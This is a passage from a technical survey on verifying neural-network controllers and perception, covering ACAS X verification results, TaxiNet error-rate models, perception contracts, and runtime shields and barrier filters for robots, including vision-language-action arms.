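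They also tried reachability tools on the original network, with starting states that covered 0.009% of the range NCubeV analysed. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, while JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR returned "unknown". This shows how useful a good invariant is, but the comparison is not like for like, because NCubeV started from an invariant that a person had already proved. If the example's units are metres and seconds, its braking is also unrealistically strong, at 100 m/s², or about ten times the acceleration of gravity.

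### Results for airborne collision avoidance

The largest test used networks for ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing to warn pilots about other aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLU nodes and chooses one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 ft/min or more". The advisories are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

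Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and its invariant from an earlier dL proof by Jeannin and others, so they didn't have to find an invariant themselves. They analysed encounters with an aircraft in level flight, at relative heights of up to 8,000 ft and between 6 and 40 seconds before a possible collision. The networks' behaviour depends on the previous advisory, which gives eight scenarios:

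| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | Regions with violations | First violation found after (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | None | |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | None | |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 2 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 5 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 58 |
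| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 22 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 83 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 32 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network advises the pilot to climb, then to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more. A near collision follows six seconds later, although different advice would have avoided it. In some scenarios, NCubeV finds a first violation within minutes. It spends most of the remaining time listing every unsafe region. Engineers can use this list to retrain the network or to decide where a backup controller should take over.

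The "do not climb" proof needed the exact check in the fourth step, because the linear approximation alone produced false alarms. For each advisory, the dL model specifies only a range of vertical speeds and a minimum acceleration, whereas the aircraft benchmark in the ARCH competition fixed how the pilot responds.

The two positive results also have limits. They leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", so they don't show that the network issues an alert whenever it should. When Teuber and colleagues let the other aircraft climb or descend, they found violations even after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend".

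A violation means that the network leaves the envelope in some state in the invariant. A crash may still be impossible, because the envelope may be stricter than necessary or the network may never bring the system to that state. For the aircraft, the team confirmed the danger by constructing specific near collisions.

Testing can also miss real violations. In another experiment, the team trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind, and the Zeppelin flew for 30,000 time steps without crashing. NCubeV then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to violations only after particular sequences of gusts, which the simulator's random wind hardly ever produced.

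### Finding the invariant

The invariant for the simple car was the safety requirement itself, but for the cruise controller it had to include the braking distance. In general, someone has to understand the machine well enough to guess the right invariant and then guide KeYmaera X through the proof. This takes skill and time, but the proof still holds after a network is retrained, so an engineer has to repeat only the solver's check.

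Software can now do part of this work. The algorithm in *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) starts from a sketch that contains the differential equations and the possible actions but leaves blank the conditions under which each action is safe. It fills in the blanks and is designed to make the envelope as permissive as possible.

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, used a language model, GPT-5, to propose proofs for KeYmaera X to check. If a proof failed, the model summarised what had gone wrong and tried again. The five test problems included a train with air brakes and a cooling system for a nuclear plant, which had taken a human expert three days to prove. The new system proved all five problems, each within eight runs and a budget of $24, and constructed envelopes for four, whereas KeYmaera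 X's existing automation solved none.

Language models make mistakes, but a wrong proof step does no harm here because KeYmaera X rejects it. Five problems are a small sample, and none contained a neural network.

### Dependence on the modelled physics

"Unlimited time" means for as long as the machine behaves like the model. Suppose the simple car is at p = 1 m with T = 0.5 s. The envelope allows v = −1.9 m/s, which would leave the car at 0.05 m. If the computer takes 0.6 s just once, the car ends up at −0.14 m.

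The cruise-control proof assumes that the car in front never brakes, which is unrealistic. The highway model by Prebet and colleagues drops this assumption but requires a more complex condition. Engineers can build such uncertainty into the model, as Mitsch and colleagues did for sensors and motors, but each addition makes the proof harder and usually narrows the envelope.

Another gap is that VerSAILLE joins the KeYmaera X proof and the NCubeV result by a pen-and-paper argument, as Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. No machine checks that both use the same specification. The tool these researchers built, Vehicle, generates the solver's queries and the theorem prover's assumptions from a single specification. (Teuber is an author of both this paper and the VerSAILLE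 paper.)

They used it for the car that has to stay on the road in a crosswind. If the network receives the current and previous sensor readings s and r, both between −3.25 and 3.25, it is enough that

−1.25 < N(s, r) + 2s − r < 1.25

A person proves in the theorem prover that this condition keeps the car on the road forever, and Marabou checks that the network satisfies it. *Vancomycert* applies the same method to a controller that doses an antibiotic. Both conditions are linear in the network's inputs and output. Vehicle can already express nonlinear conditions, but Daggitt and colleagues report that the solvers for them don't yet support the file format Vehicle needs. The proof also depends on the solver's answer being correct, since the theorem prover receives the network property as an assumption.

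### Small networks with few inputs

The airborne networks, with 270 ReLU nodes, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified at the time of their paper. They compare this with about 30 nodes in related work on unlimited time. In the worst case, verification time grows exponentially with the number of nodes and doubly exponentially with the number of inputs. The cruise controller has two inputs, and the airborne analysis varied three quantities.

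The machine's motion can also be too complicated for KeYmaera X, as *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) judged for a drone with six state variables. The study therefore split its goal into two simpler tasks, one that ignored the overall dynamics and one that covered only a limited time. Since dL can express nonlinear equations, the difficulty is probably in finding a proof rather than stating the claim.

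More computing power alone would not extend the method to a network that steers from camera images. The specification p > 0 → p + T·v⁺ > 0 refers to the car's position, and a verifier can use it only if that position is one of the network's inputs. A camera-based network receives thousands of pixel values instead.

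## When the learned component is the perception system

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that helps an airplane follow the centre line of a taxiway. It takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and estimates the plane's distance from the line and its heading error. To prove these estimates correct, an engineer would need a formula that gives the true position for every image, but such a formula would make the network unnecessary.

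### No formula for a runway

Perception networks have no specification comparable to the old controller that the Segway's network had to match or the control envelope for the car's network. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives this lack of specifications as the reason safety analysis is hard for robots that depend on these networks.

The camera is a second unknown. If s is the robot's true state and e is everything else that affects the picture, such as light, weather and dirt on the lens, then

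image = g(s, e) and estimate = h(image)

The engineer knows the network h exactly but has no usable description of g. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that one would have to define all the images that look like a runway. Some researchers have modelled particular cameras and laser scanners in detail, but Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, judge that these models do not generalise to real systems.

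A verifier can still prove local robustness, which means small changes to the pixels of a given image change the network's output only slightly. Katz and colleagues note that this property covers noise but misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks. Local robustness also doesn't show that the output for the original image was right.

### One error in two models

Suppose the corridor robot uses a neural network to estimate distances from camera images, and its software raises the event *obstacle* when the estimate falls to 1.0 m. The robot needs up to 0.9 m to stop. If the network overestimates the distance by 0.3 m, the software raises the event when the obstacle is only 0.7 m away, and the robot may hit it.

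In a reactive model, this error is a missed event. The obstacle is close enough to report, but the trace does not contain *obstacle* yet. As with the turning fault, the software still satisfies G (obstacle → F stop). An underestimate produces a false event, so the robot stops for an obstacle that is still far away. The engineer can model both errors by letting the environment drop or insert events, with a probability for each.

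In such a model, a perception error has an effect only if it puts the measured distance on the wrong side of the threshold. With a 1 m threshold, reading 3 m as 2.5 m changes nothing, but reading 0.99 m as 1.01 m delays the event.

In a physical model, the size of the error matters. The estimate is d + w, where d is the true distance and w is an error of at most b in either direction. If b = 0.1 m and the network runs continuously, the estimate reaches 1.0 m before the true distance falls below 0.9 m, so the robot stops in time, but the proof fails if b = 0.3 m.

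### TaxiNet as a table of error rates

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) verified reactive properties of a system that uses TaxiNet. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network's output is wrong in each situation, then analysed the resulting model with probabilistic model checking.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides position and heading into bands because the table needs a finite number of situations. Five position bands, each 3.2 m wide, cover 8 m on either side of the line, and three heading bands cover 35 degrees to the left and right. Any position or heading outside these bands is a failure.

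Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions. For heading, the counts were:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Overall, TaxiNet put 70% of the images in the correct heading band and 62% in the correct position band. At each step, the model draws a position reading and a heading reading at random from the rows for the true state. The controller uses these readings to choose whether to go straight, turn left or turn right, and the plane moves to its next band.

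Păsăreanu and colleagues show the failure probabilities only as graphs, but their code and tables are enough to work out a short run by hand. Suppose the plane starts on the line and heading straight. It can leave the taxiway after three moves at the earliest:

1. The controller wrongly turns right (probability 0.266), usually because TaxiNet has read a straight heading as left. The plane is now right of the line and heading right.
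2. The controller should turn left but goes straight (0.199).
3. It makes the same mistake in the next band (0.172).

The product is 0.0091. The mirror-image route on the left adds less than 0.0001, so the plane leaves the taxiway within three moves about 0.9% of the time.

The team also added a check on values inside the network. It rejects about 18% of images as likely to cause errors, and the system then takes another picture. With the error rates for the remaining images, the same calculation gives about 0.4%.

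The measured rates come from a sample, so they are uncertain too. A tool called FACT turns the counts into a confidence interval for the failure probability, but it couldn't analyze more than three moves in two hours. PRISM, which treats the rates as exact, analyzed 29 moves in under a tenth of a second.

The reported intervals also omit misreadings that never occurred in the data. The perception system classified none of the 2,101 left-heading images as right-heading. But if the true rate of this error were one in a thousand, a sample of that size would still contain none about 12% of the time.

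### Reachability over generated images

Katz and colleagues studied the same task on the physical side, for a Cessna that taxis down a runway at 5 m/s in a flight simulator. Their network is much smaller than Boeing's. It receives a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels and estimates the plane's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The steering angle is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

with both estimates in place of the true values. Overestimating p by 1 m therefore changes the steering by 0.74 degrees.

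The team trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to stand in for the camera. In a GAN, one network generates images while another learns to tell them from the training images, which here were 10,000 simulator images of a 200 m stretch of runway. The generator's inputs are p, θ and two latent variables, which represent other variation in the image, such as which part of a painted dash is in view. Because verifiers cannot handle the best image generators, the team trained a simpler ReLU network to copy the first generator's output.

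Connecting the generator to the perception network gives a single network that goes from four numbers to an estimate of the state, with the pixels hidden in the middle. This makes ordinary reachability analysis possible:

1. Divide the range of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all allowed values of the latent variables.
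3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the plane could enter next.

The analysis showed that the plane stays on the runway from any position across its 20 m width if the heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive when the plane was near the edge and pointing outwards. For starting headings within 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and then stopped changing, so the guarantee for those headings has no time limit. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) later repeated the analysis with up to two control steps in one query, which required two more latent variables per step.

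These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one, and the worst match differed only slightly, in the angle of the runway's edge line. But the generator had learned from these same images, which all came from one stretch of runway. The team had also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because, in early results, the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. They report that this hardly affected how closely the generated images matched the training images.

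A small difference in pixels could still make a large difference to the estimate. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) therefore compares the states that the perception network estimates from generated images with those it estimates from images kept out of training. The paper applies this test to taxiing and emergency braking, but attempts verification only for braking, since others have already verified the taxiing benchmark.

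The two taxiing results concern different networks and different images, so a 0.9% chance of failure in three moves in one need not contradict the finding in the other that the plane never leaves the runway. The probabilistic model also represents motion crudely, because it has no speed and a single wrong turn moves the plane into the next band. The generator-based analysis models motion more carefully, but it excludes any image that the generator never learned to make, even one common on real airfields.

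### Perception contracts

Neither method tells an engineer how accurate the perception network needs to be. A perception contract does. It assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

- For every state x in an invariant region R, and every environment in a stated range, the network's estimate is in M(x).
- If the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the closed loop stays in R.

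The first condition provides the specification that the network lacked. The second is about the controller and the plant, so an engineer can prove it without looking at any images.

Take the robot that drives up to a line on the floor, with its speed in m/s equal to its distance in metres and a new command every 0.5 s. Suppose a camera network now overestimates the distance x by b. The robot drives at x + b, and half a second later its distance from the line is

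x − 0.5(x + b) = 0.5(x − b)

The robot stays on the right side of the line exactly when the network's overestimate b is no larger than the distance x to the line. At 1 m, the network may overestimate by up to 1 m, but at 10 cm only by 10 cm. Underestimates merely slow the robot down. A single bound for the whole floor would have to be as strict as the bound at the line, where no overestimate is safe. The engineer can relax the contract by making the robot aim for a point 0.2 m short of the line, which raises the permitted overestimate to x + 0.2 m.

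The first condition still covers more images than anyone can check, so engineers estimate the contract from data. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) calls the contract a specification for testing. The paper presents an algorithm that refines contracts using data and the safety requirement, and applies it to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. The algorithm also finds conditions under which safety may fail, such as a low sun.

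A running robot has the estimate but not the true state x, so it cannot look up M(x). *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead gives a method for learning a map from each estimate to its possible error. If the estimated distance is 0.5 m and the error is at most 0.1 m, the controller can plan for any true distance from 0.4 to 0.6 m.

### An error bound with 95% confidence

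A bound estimated from data should come with a probability that it holds. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, obtain this probability through conformal prediction, which requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. They record the largest perception error in each of N complete runs. If a new run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to fall at any rank among the recorded ones. With N = 1,500, the largest error in a new run therefore has at least a 95% probability of being no greater than the 1,426th smallest recorded value.

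They do this separately for each region of the state space, since a network may be accurate in one region and poor in another. The regions must share the permitted 5% chance of failure. If seven regions share it equally, each region's bound may fail in 0.71% of runs, and the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%. Reachability analysis then assumes that all the bounds hold, so its result also holds with at least 95% confidence.

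The test system was Mountain Car, a simulated car too weak to climb a hill without first rolling back to gather speed. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. Geng and colleagues recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to test them. A genetic algorithm chose the regions to keep the reachable sets small.

| Error bounds | Total width of reachable sets | Verification time (hours) | Test runs within the bounds |
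|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 116 | 95.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 107 | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 256 | 95.2% |
| Best earlier method, one bound per time step | 5.508 | 48 | 94.2% |

Using seven regions gave the tightest result but took more than five times as long as the earlier method, because the analysis has to branch whenever the reachable set overlaps several regions.

The 95% applies to a whole run. Up to one run in twenty may have larger errors than the proof allows, though such a run won't necessarily end in a crash. That is a weak guarantee for a passenger aircraft, but reducing that to one run in a million would require at least 999,999 recorded runs before the method could give any finite bound.

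### Successive frames and new conditions

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that images are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but consecutive frames on a real taxiway share the same light, wet patches and dirt on the lens. In the three-move failure, the controller has to make the same mistake twice, and the model gives the second mistake a probability of 0.172, as if it were independent of the first. If whatever caused the first mistake always caused the second, the chance of leaving the taxiway would be 0.266 × 0.199, or about 5%, nearly six times the model's estimate.

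Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking the runs by their worst error. Frames within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent. A simpler approach would set a separate bound at each of the 90 steps and split the 5% among them, but 1,500 runs would be too few to give any finite bound.

The new run must still come from the same source as the recorded ones, with the same controller. Geng and colleagues describe their blurred images as a distribution shift, which is true relative to the sharp training images, but the runs used to set the bounds had the same blur as the runs used to test them. The experiment therefore shows that the method works with a network operating outside its training conditions, but it doesn't show what happens when conditions change after the bounds are measured.

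Peper and colleagues address that case. They begin with a table of error rates, as for TaxiNet, but give each rate as an interval wide enough to reflect the limited data. The model checker then uses the worst values within those intervals. Before the robot moves to a new environment, engineers collect fresh data there and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. They can then state how confident they are that the model still applies and, if it does, the minimum probability that the robot is safe.

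Peper and colleagues tested the check on a simulated agent that heads for a waypoint using noisy estimates of its position. In four samples from the original environment, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a constant bias in the estimates, it was 0.00, and the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. They left out changes less severe than these because they couldn't establish whether the model still applied, but a mild shift that nobody notices may be more dangerous.

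The reported confidence is also the median over all states, so it can be high even when the model is wrong in almost half of them. The median was chosen because states with little data would otherwise lower the figure.

The safety probability depends heavily on how finely the model divides the space. For the waypoint agent, it rose from 0.036 with tiles one unit wide to 0.9998 with tiles half a unit wide. The reported safety probability for a camera-based Mountain Car is 0.9991, but this is for starting states such as one at top speed about four steps from the goal.

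Engineers run this check before deployment, using data they have already collected. It can show that a new airport differs from the old one, but it won't detect the sun entering the camera's view during a landing.

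## Runtime monitors and shields

No controller in the 2026 ARCH competition had more than a thousand nodes, whereas some robot arms now run on networks with billions of weights. Engineers can't verify networks that large in advance, but they can check each proposed action before the robot carries it out. A runtime monitor performs this check, and a shield also blocks or replaces any action that fails it. The proof then concerns the check and the replacement action instead of the network.

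### Two controllers and a switch

The Simplex architecture pairs an untrusted advanced controller with a trusted baseline controller. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the robot. The baseline controller is less capable but simple enough to verify. In every cycle, a decision module reads the robot's state and selects one of the two controllers.

Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, used Event-B to verify such a design for a car that must stop at a marked point on the shoulder of a road. In Event-B, an engineer starts with an abstract model and adds detail in steps, proving that each version refines the one before. Kobayashi et al. assume very little about the advanced controller, mainly that it keeps to the speed limit and to what the engine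 and brakes can physically do.

The car is safe as long as it can still brake comfortably before the marked point, so the distance left must be at least v²/(2b). The decision module must switch controllers before the car reaches this limit, because a switch takes effect only in the next cycle. It therefore checks whether the car would still have room to brake if the advanced controller accelerated as hard as possible for two cycles. If so, the advanced controller stays in control. Kobayashi and colleagues derived this condition while attempting the proof.

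Suppose the car drives at 10 m/s, a cycle lasts 1 s, full acceleration is 2 m/s² and comfortable braking is 4 m/s². In two cycles the car could cover 24 m and reach 14 m/s, and it would then need another 24.5 m to stop. The baseline controller therefore takes over when the marked point is less than 48.5 m away. If the rule covered only one cycle, this threshold would be 29 m. The advanced controller would then stay in control at 40 m, and two cycles later the car could be 16 m from the point but need 24.5 m to stop.

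Braking immediately from 10 m/s takes only 12.5 m. The rule may therefore take control from the network 36 m earlier than necessary, because the decision module doesn't know whether the network was about to brake anyway.

The baseline controller also has to behave sensibly. If it only braked, the car might stop in a traffic lane, so the controller in this design continues to the marked point and stops the car there.

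### A game against a trolley

For requirements about events, a tool can compute which actions to allow. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method. It needs a finite model of the robot and its surroundings, and it treats the surroundings as an opponent that will break the requirement if it can. (Usage of the word varies. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that in formal methods a "shield" may be a controller synthesised from temporal logic, while in robotics "runtime shielding" means any filter that intercepts actions and changes them as little as possible.)

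Suppose the corridor has four cells, with a dead end on the left and a bay beside cell 2:

```
        [bay]
          |
[1] --- [2] --- [3] --- [4]  <- trolley
```

In each step, the robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Then the trolley moves one cell to the left or waits. It never reverses and is too wide for the bay. The requirement is

G ¬collision

where ¬ means "not" and a collision means that both are in the same cell.

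The tool works backwards. It starts with the collisions and adds every state in which the trolley can force a bad outcome whatever the robot does:

1. With the robot in cell 1 and the trolley in cell 2, the robot can wait, and the trolley can run into it, or it can drive into the trolley. This state is dangerous.
2. With the robot in cell 1 and the trolley in cell 3, the robot can wait, and the trolley can move to cell 2, which produces the state from the first round. Or the robot can move to cell 2, and the trolley can hit it there. This state is dangerous too.
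3. The next round adds nothing, so the computation ends.

An action is safe if no reply from the trolley leads to a collision or a dangerous state. While the robot is to the left of the trolley, the permitted moves are:

| Robot in cell | Trolley in cell | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Go to 2 |
| 1 | 3 or 2 | None |
| 2 | 4 | Wait, or go to the bay |
| 2 | 3 | Go to the bay |
| 3 | 4 | Go to 2 |

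The first row shows why the tool has to look ahead. If the robot waits in the dead end when the trolley appears, a collision is still three steps away, but the robot can no longer guarantee avoiding it.

Some requirements depend on the past, such as "the robot does not enter cell 1 until an operator has cleared it". For these, the tool turns the formula into an automaton and solves the game on the combined states of the automaton and the model, much as a model checker explores them. Solving time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions, and Könighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states. The engineer can make the model smaller by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the robot's destination.

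A shield of this kind doesn't make the robot do its job, so it would let the robot stay in the bay forever. The monitors in *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, have the same limit. They reject a run only after a finite sequence of steps has broken the rule, so they can catch a robot that enters before clearance but can't ensure that clearance ever comes.

### Restricting the choice or correcting it

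Suppose the robot is in cell 2, the trolley is in cell 4, and the network ranks moving to cell 1 first, moving to the bay second, and waiting third. A pre-shield gives the network a list of the permitted moves, and the network chooses the bay. A post-shield lets the network choose cell 1 and then replaces that move, perhaps with waiting.

A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the network, but it works only with learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any network. If the network is still learning when the shield replaces its action, training may credit the original action with the reward for the replacement, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the robot carried out.

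In one simulation, a drone learned to deliver packages while a second drone tried to hit it. With a pre-shield, the learner never collided, even during training, and learned the task much faster than a learner without a shield.

A shield that treats the surroundings as an opponent can block almost every action, so an engineer may use probabilities instead. The shield then allows an action if the risk of a violation within a set number of steps does not exceed a threshold, assuming the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the robot chooses four times between a safe action and one with a 10% risk of failure, and the threshold is 10%. The shield allows the risky action each time because the robot could still choose the safe action from then on. A robot that takes the risky action all four times fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about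 34%.

### Checking commands against a proved envelope

For motion, the ModelPlex condition from a dL proof can serve as the check. For the car that had to stay at a positive position, with p = 1 m and T = 0.5 s, a command of −3 m/s fails this check.

VeriPhy, a toolchain that Bohrer, Tan and colleagues published in 2018, replaces such a command with a fallback action proved safe, such as v = 0. It also produces machine code for the monitor and a proof that the code agrees with the dL model. In Justified Speculative Control, published by Fulton and Platzer the same year, the learner takes its highest-ranked action that passes the check. If it ranks −3 m/s first, −1.5 m/s second and 0 third, it uses −1.5 m/s and the car stops 0.25 m short of the limit. Könighofer and colleagues regard this method as an independent invention of much the same idea as shielding, with a theorem prover in place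 of the game.

Both methods also compare the robot's measured motion with the differential equations. If the motion doesn't fit the equations, the safety proof no longer applies. VeriPhy then falls back on its safe action as a best effort, while Justified Speculative Control has the learner try to return to a state that the model covers.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A barrier certificate is a design-time proof about one particular controller. A control barrier function applies the same idea to whatever command arrives while the robot runs. It is a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. (The certificate B had the opposite sign.) A command u has to satisfy

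ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

In each cycle, the filter finds the permitted command closest to the network's:

minimise ‖u − u_net‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x)

For most robots the inequality is linear in u, so a standard solver can find the answer within milliseconds.

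For the simple car, h is the position p and ḣ is the velocity v, so the condition is v ≥ −αp. With α = 1 and p = 1 m, the filter changes a velocity of −3 m/s to −1 m/s and leaves −0.5 m/s unchanged.

The guarantee assumes that the filter acts continuously. If the car instead holds each command for T seconds, the fastest permitted approach takes it from p to (1 − αT)·p, which is positive only when αT is less than 1. With α = 10 and T = 0.5 s, a car 1 m from the limit could end up 4 m past it. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses α = 10 for a robot arm that receives 20 commands a second, so αT = 0.5. With those settings, the simple car would stay safe until a delay stretched the cycle to 0.1 s.

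### No safe action, wrong models and late sensing

| Method | What the engineer must supply | What it guarantees | What happens to a rejected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified baseline controller and a switching rule | Safety whatever the advanced controller does | The baseline controller takes over |
| Shield from a game | A finite model of robot and surroundings | The temporal-logic requirement holds for every modelled behaviour of the surroundings | The network chooses again, or the shield replaces the action |
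| ModelPlex condition | A dL proof and an invariant | Safe motion for unlimited time, including between cycles | A fallback action or the best permitted one |
| Barrier filter | The function h and equations of motion | h never becomes negative, if the filter acts continuously | The filter uses the nearest permitted command |

All four also need an accurate measurement of the current state, and each guarantee holds only if the robot starts in a safe state.

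In the corridor, no move is safe once the robot is in cell 1 and the trolley in cell 3. The shield prevents the robot from reaching this state from a safe one, but the robot might start there or the model might be wrong. Könighofer and colleagues recommend choosing a fallback in advance, such as braking or landing. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that checks some conditions before each action and others afterwards, and halts the robot permanently after any violation. Halting is reasonable for an arm on a workbench, but a Segway falls over if its motors stop.

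Barrier filters can also have no solution when a robot is near several obstacles, because its command must satisfy several inequalities at once. When this happens, the filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) carries out the network's original command and logs the event, so it offers no protection when the robot has least room. Agarwal suggests adding safe fallback behaviours in future work. Another option is to add a slack variable, as in the formulation in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), which lets the solver break the limit for a penalty. The solver then always returns a command, but that command may be unsafe.

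A shield can permit unsafe actions if its model is wrong. In the corridor, the shield permits the robot to wait in cell 2 while the trolley is in cell 4. If the trolley can actually move two cells in a step, it can hit the robot there.

Late sensing has a similar effect. Suppose the sensor reports the trolley's position one step late. The robot in cell 1 receives the report "cell 4" and moves to cell 2, as the table requires, but the trolley is already in cell 3 and can hit the robot. If the engineer adds the delay to the model, the shield will keep the robot out of cell 1 altogether, unless the sensor covers one more cell on the right.

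### Filters for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and returns motion commands for a robot arm. Hu and colleagues added a barrier filter to one such model, π0.5, without retraining it. Another model identifies the obstacle in the scene most likely to be in the way. A detector and depth cameras locate the obstacle, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper, and h measures the distance between the two.

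Agarwal extended this filter with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and with a tracker that moves the obstacle's ellipsoid as the obstacle moves. Both studies simulated tasks in which the robot had to avoid an object near its path.

| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, all tasks | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
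| Hu and colleagues, long tasks only | 83.5% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Agarwal, moving obstacles | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal, physical arm | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 runs | 13 of 16 runs | 11 of 16 runs |

In the simulated tests, any displacement of the obstacle by more than 1 mm counts as a collision. In Agarwal's tests with moving obstacles, the share of runs with recorded contact between the robot and an obstacle fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

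The filter can improve task success because an unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides the target object. But the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusual heights, and the model may not recover. Hu and colleagues observed such failures, which might explain the result for long tasks.

A filter can also increase the share of runs that fail without a collision, even if the overall success rate stays the same. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the arm avoided the obstacle but failed at its task in 1.5% of runs without a filter and in 21.9% with five ellipsoids. Overall success stayed at about 60% because many runs that had succeeded with a collision now succeeded without one. *VLPSA* (2026), which filters the motion of the whole arm, reports a similar pattern on one set of tasks, where overall success fell but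 collision-free success nearly doubled. Some runs failed because the model kept directing the arm to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception, and some to parts of the arm that the filter does not cover. Agarwal's results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Even when the filter had the obstacle's exact position and shape, collisions occurred in 21.9% of runs when it covered only the gripper, and in 14.4% when it used five ellipsoids. The filter still did not cover the elbow and upper arm, the simulated joints did not move exactly as it predicted, and the arm held each command until the next cycle.

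Tracking the obstacle helps. When the obstacle moved 300 mm from its starting position, the collision rate was 46.0% without a filter, 30.3% with a filter that kept using the original position, and 22.4% with tracking. Exact information would have reduced it to 18.4%. In 6 of 624 runs, the system named the wrong object and guarded that instead.

Agarwal's inequality also has no term for the obstacle's speed, which was 50 mm/s in these tests. If the simple car's limit moved towards the car at that speed, a filter with α = 10 would let the limit get up to 5 mm past the car before making the car retreat equally fast. The keep-out region therefore needs at least 5 mm of extra margin.

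Another difficulty is that these models produce commands in batches, ten at a time in Agarwal's system, and receive no information about any corrections until the next batch. *LIBERO-Safety* therefore filters a whole batch together.

All of these filters keep the arm away from an object entirely. A robot that wipes a table or hands something to a person needs a limit on contact force instead, and Agarwal notes that tasks involving contact with the hazard need constraints beyond a keep-out region.

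### Rules for robots that plan with language models

Other robots use a language model only for planning and conventional software for movement, so the model outputs a sequence of actions, such as "go to region 2". A temporal-logic monitor can check this sequence directly.

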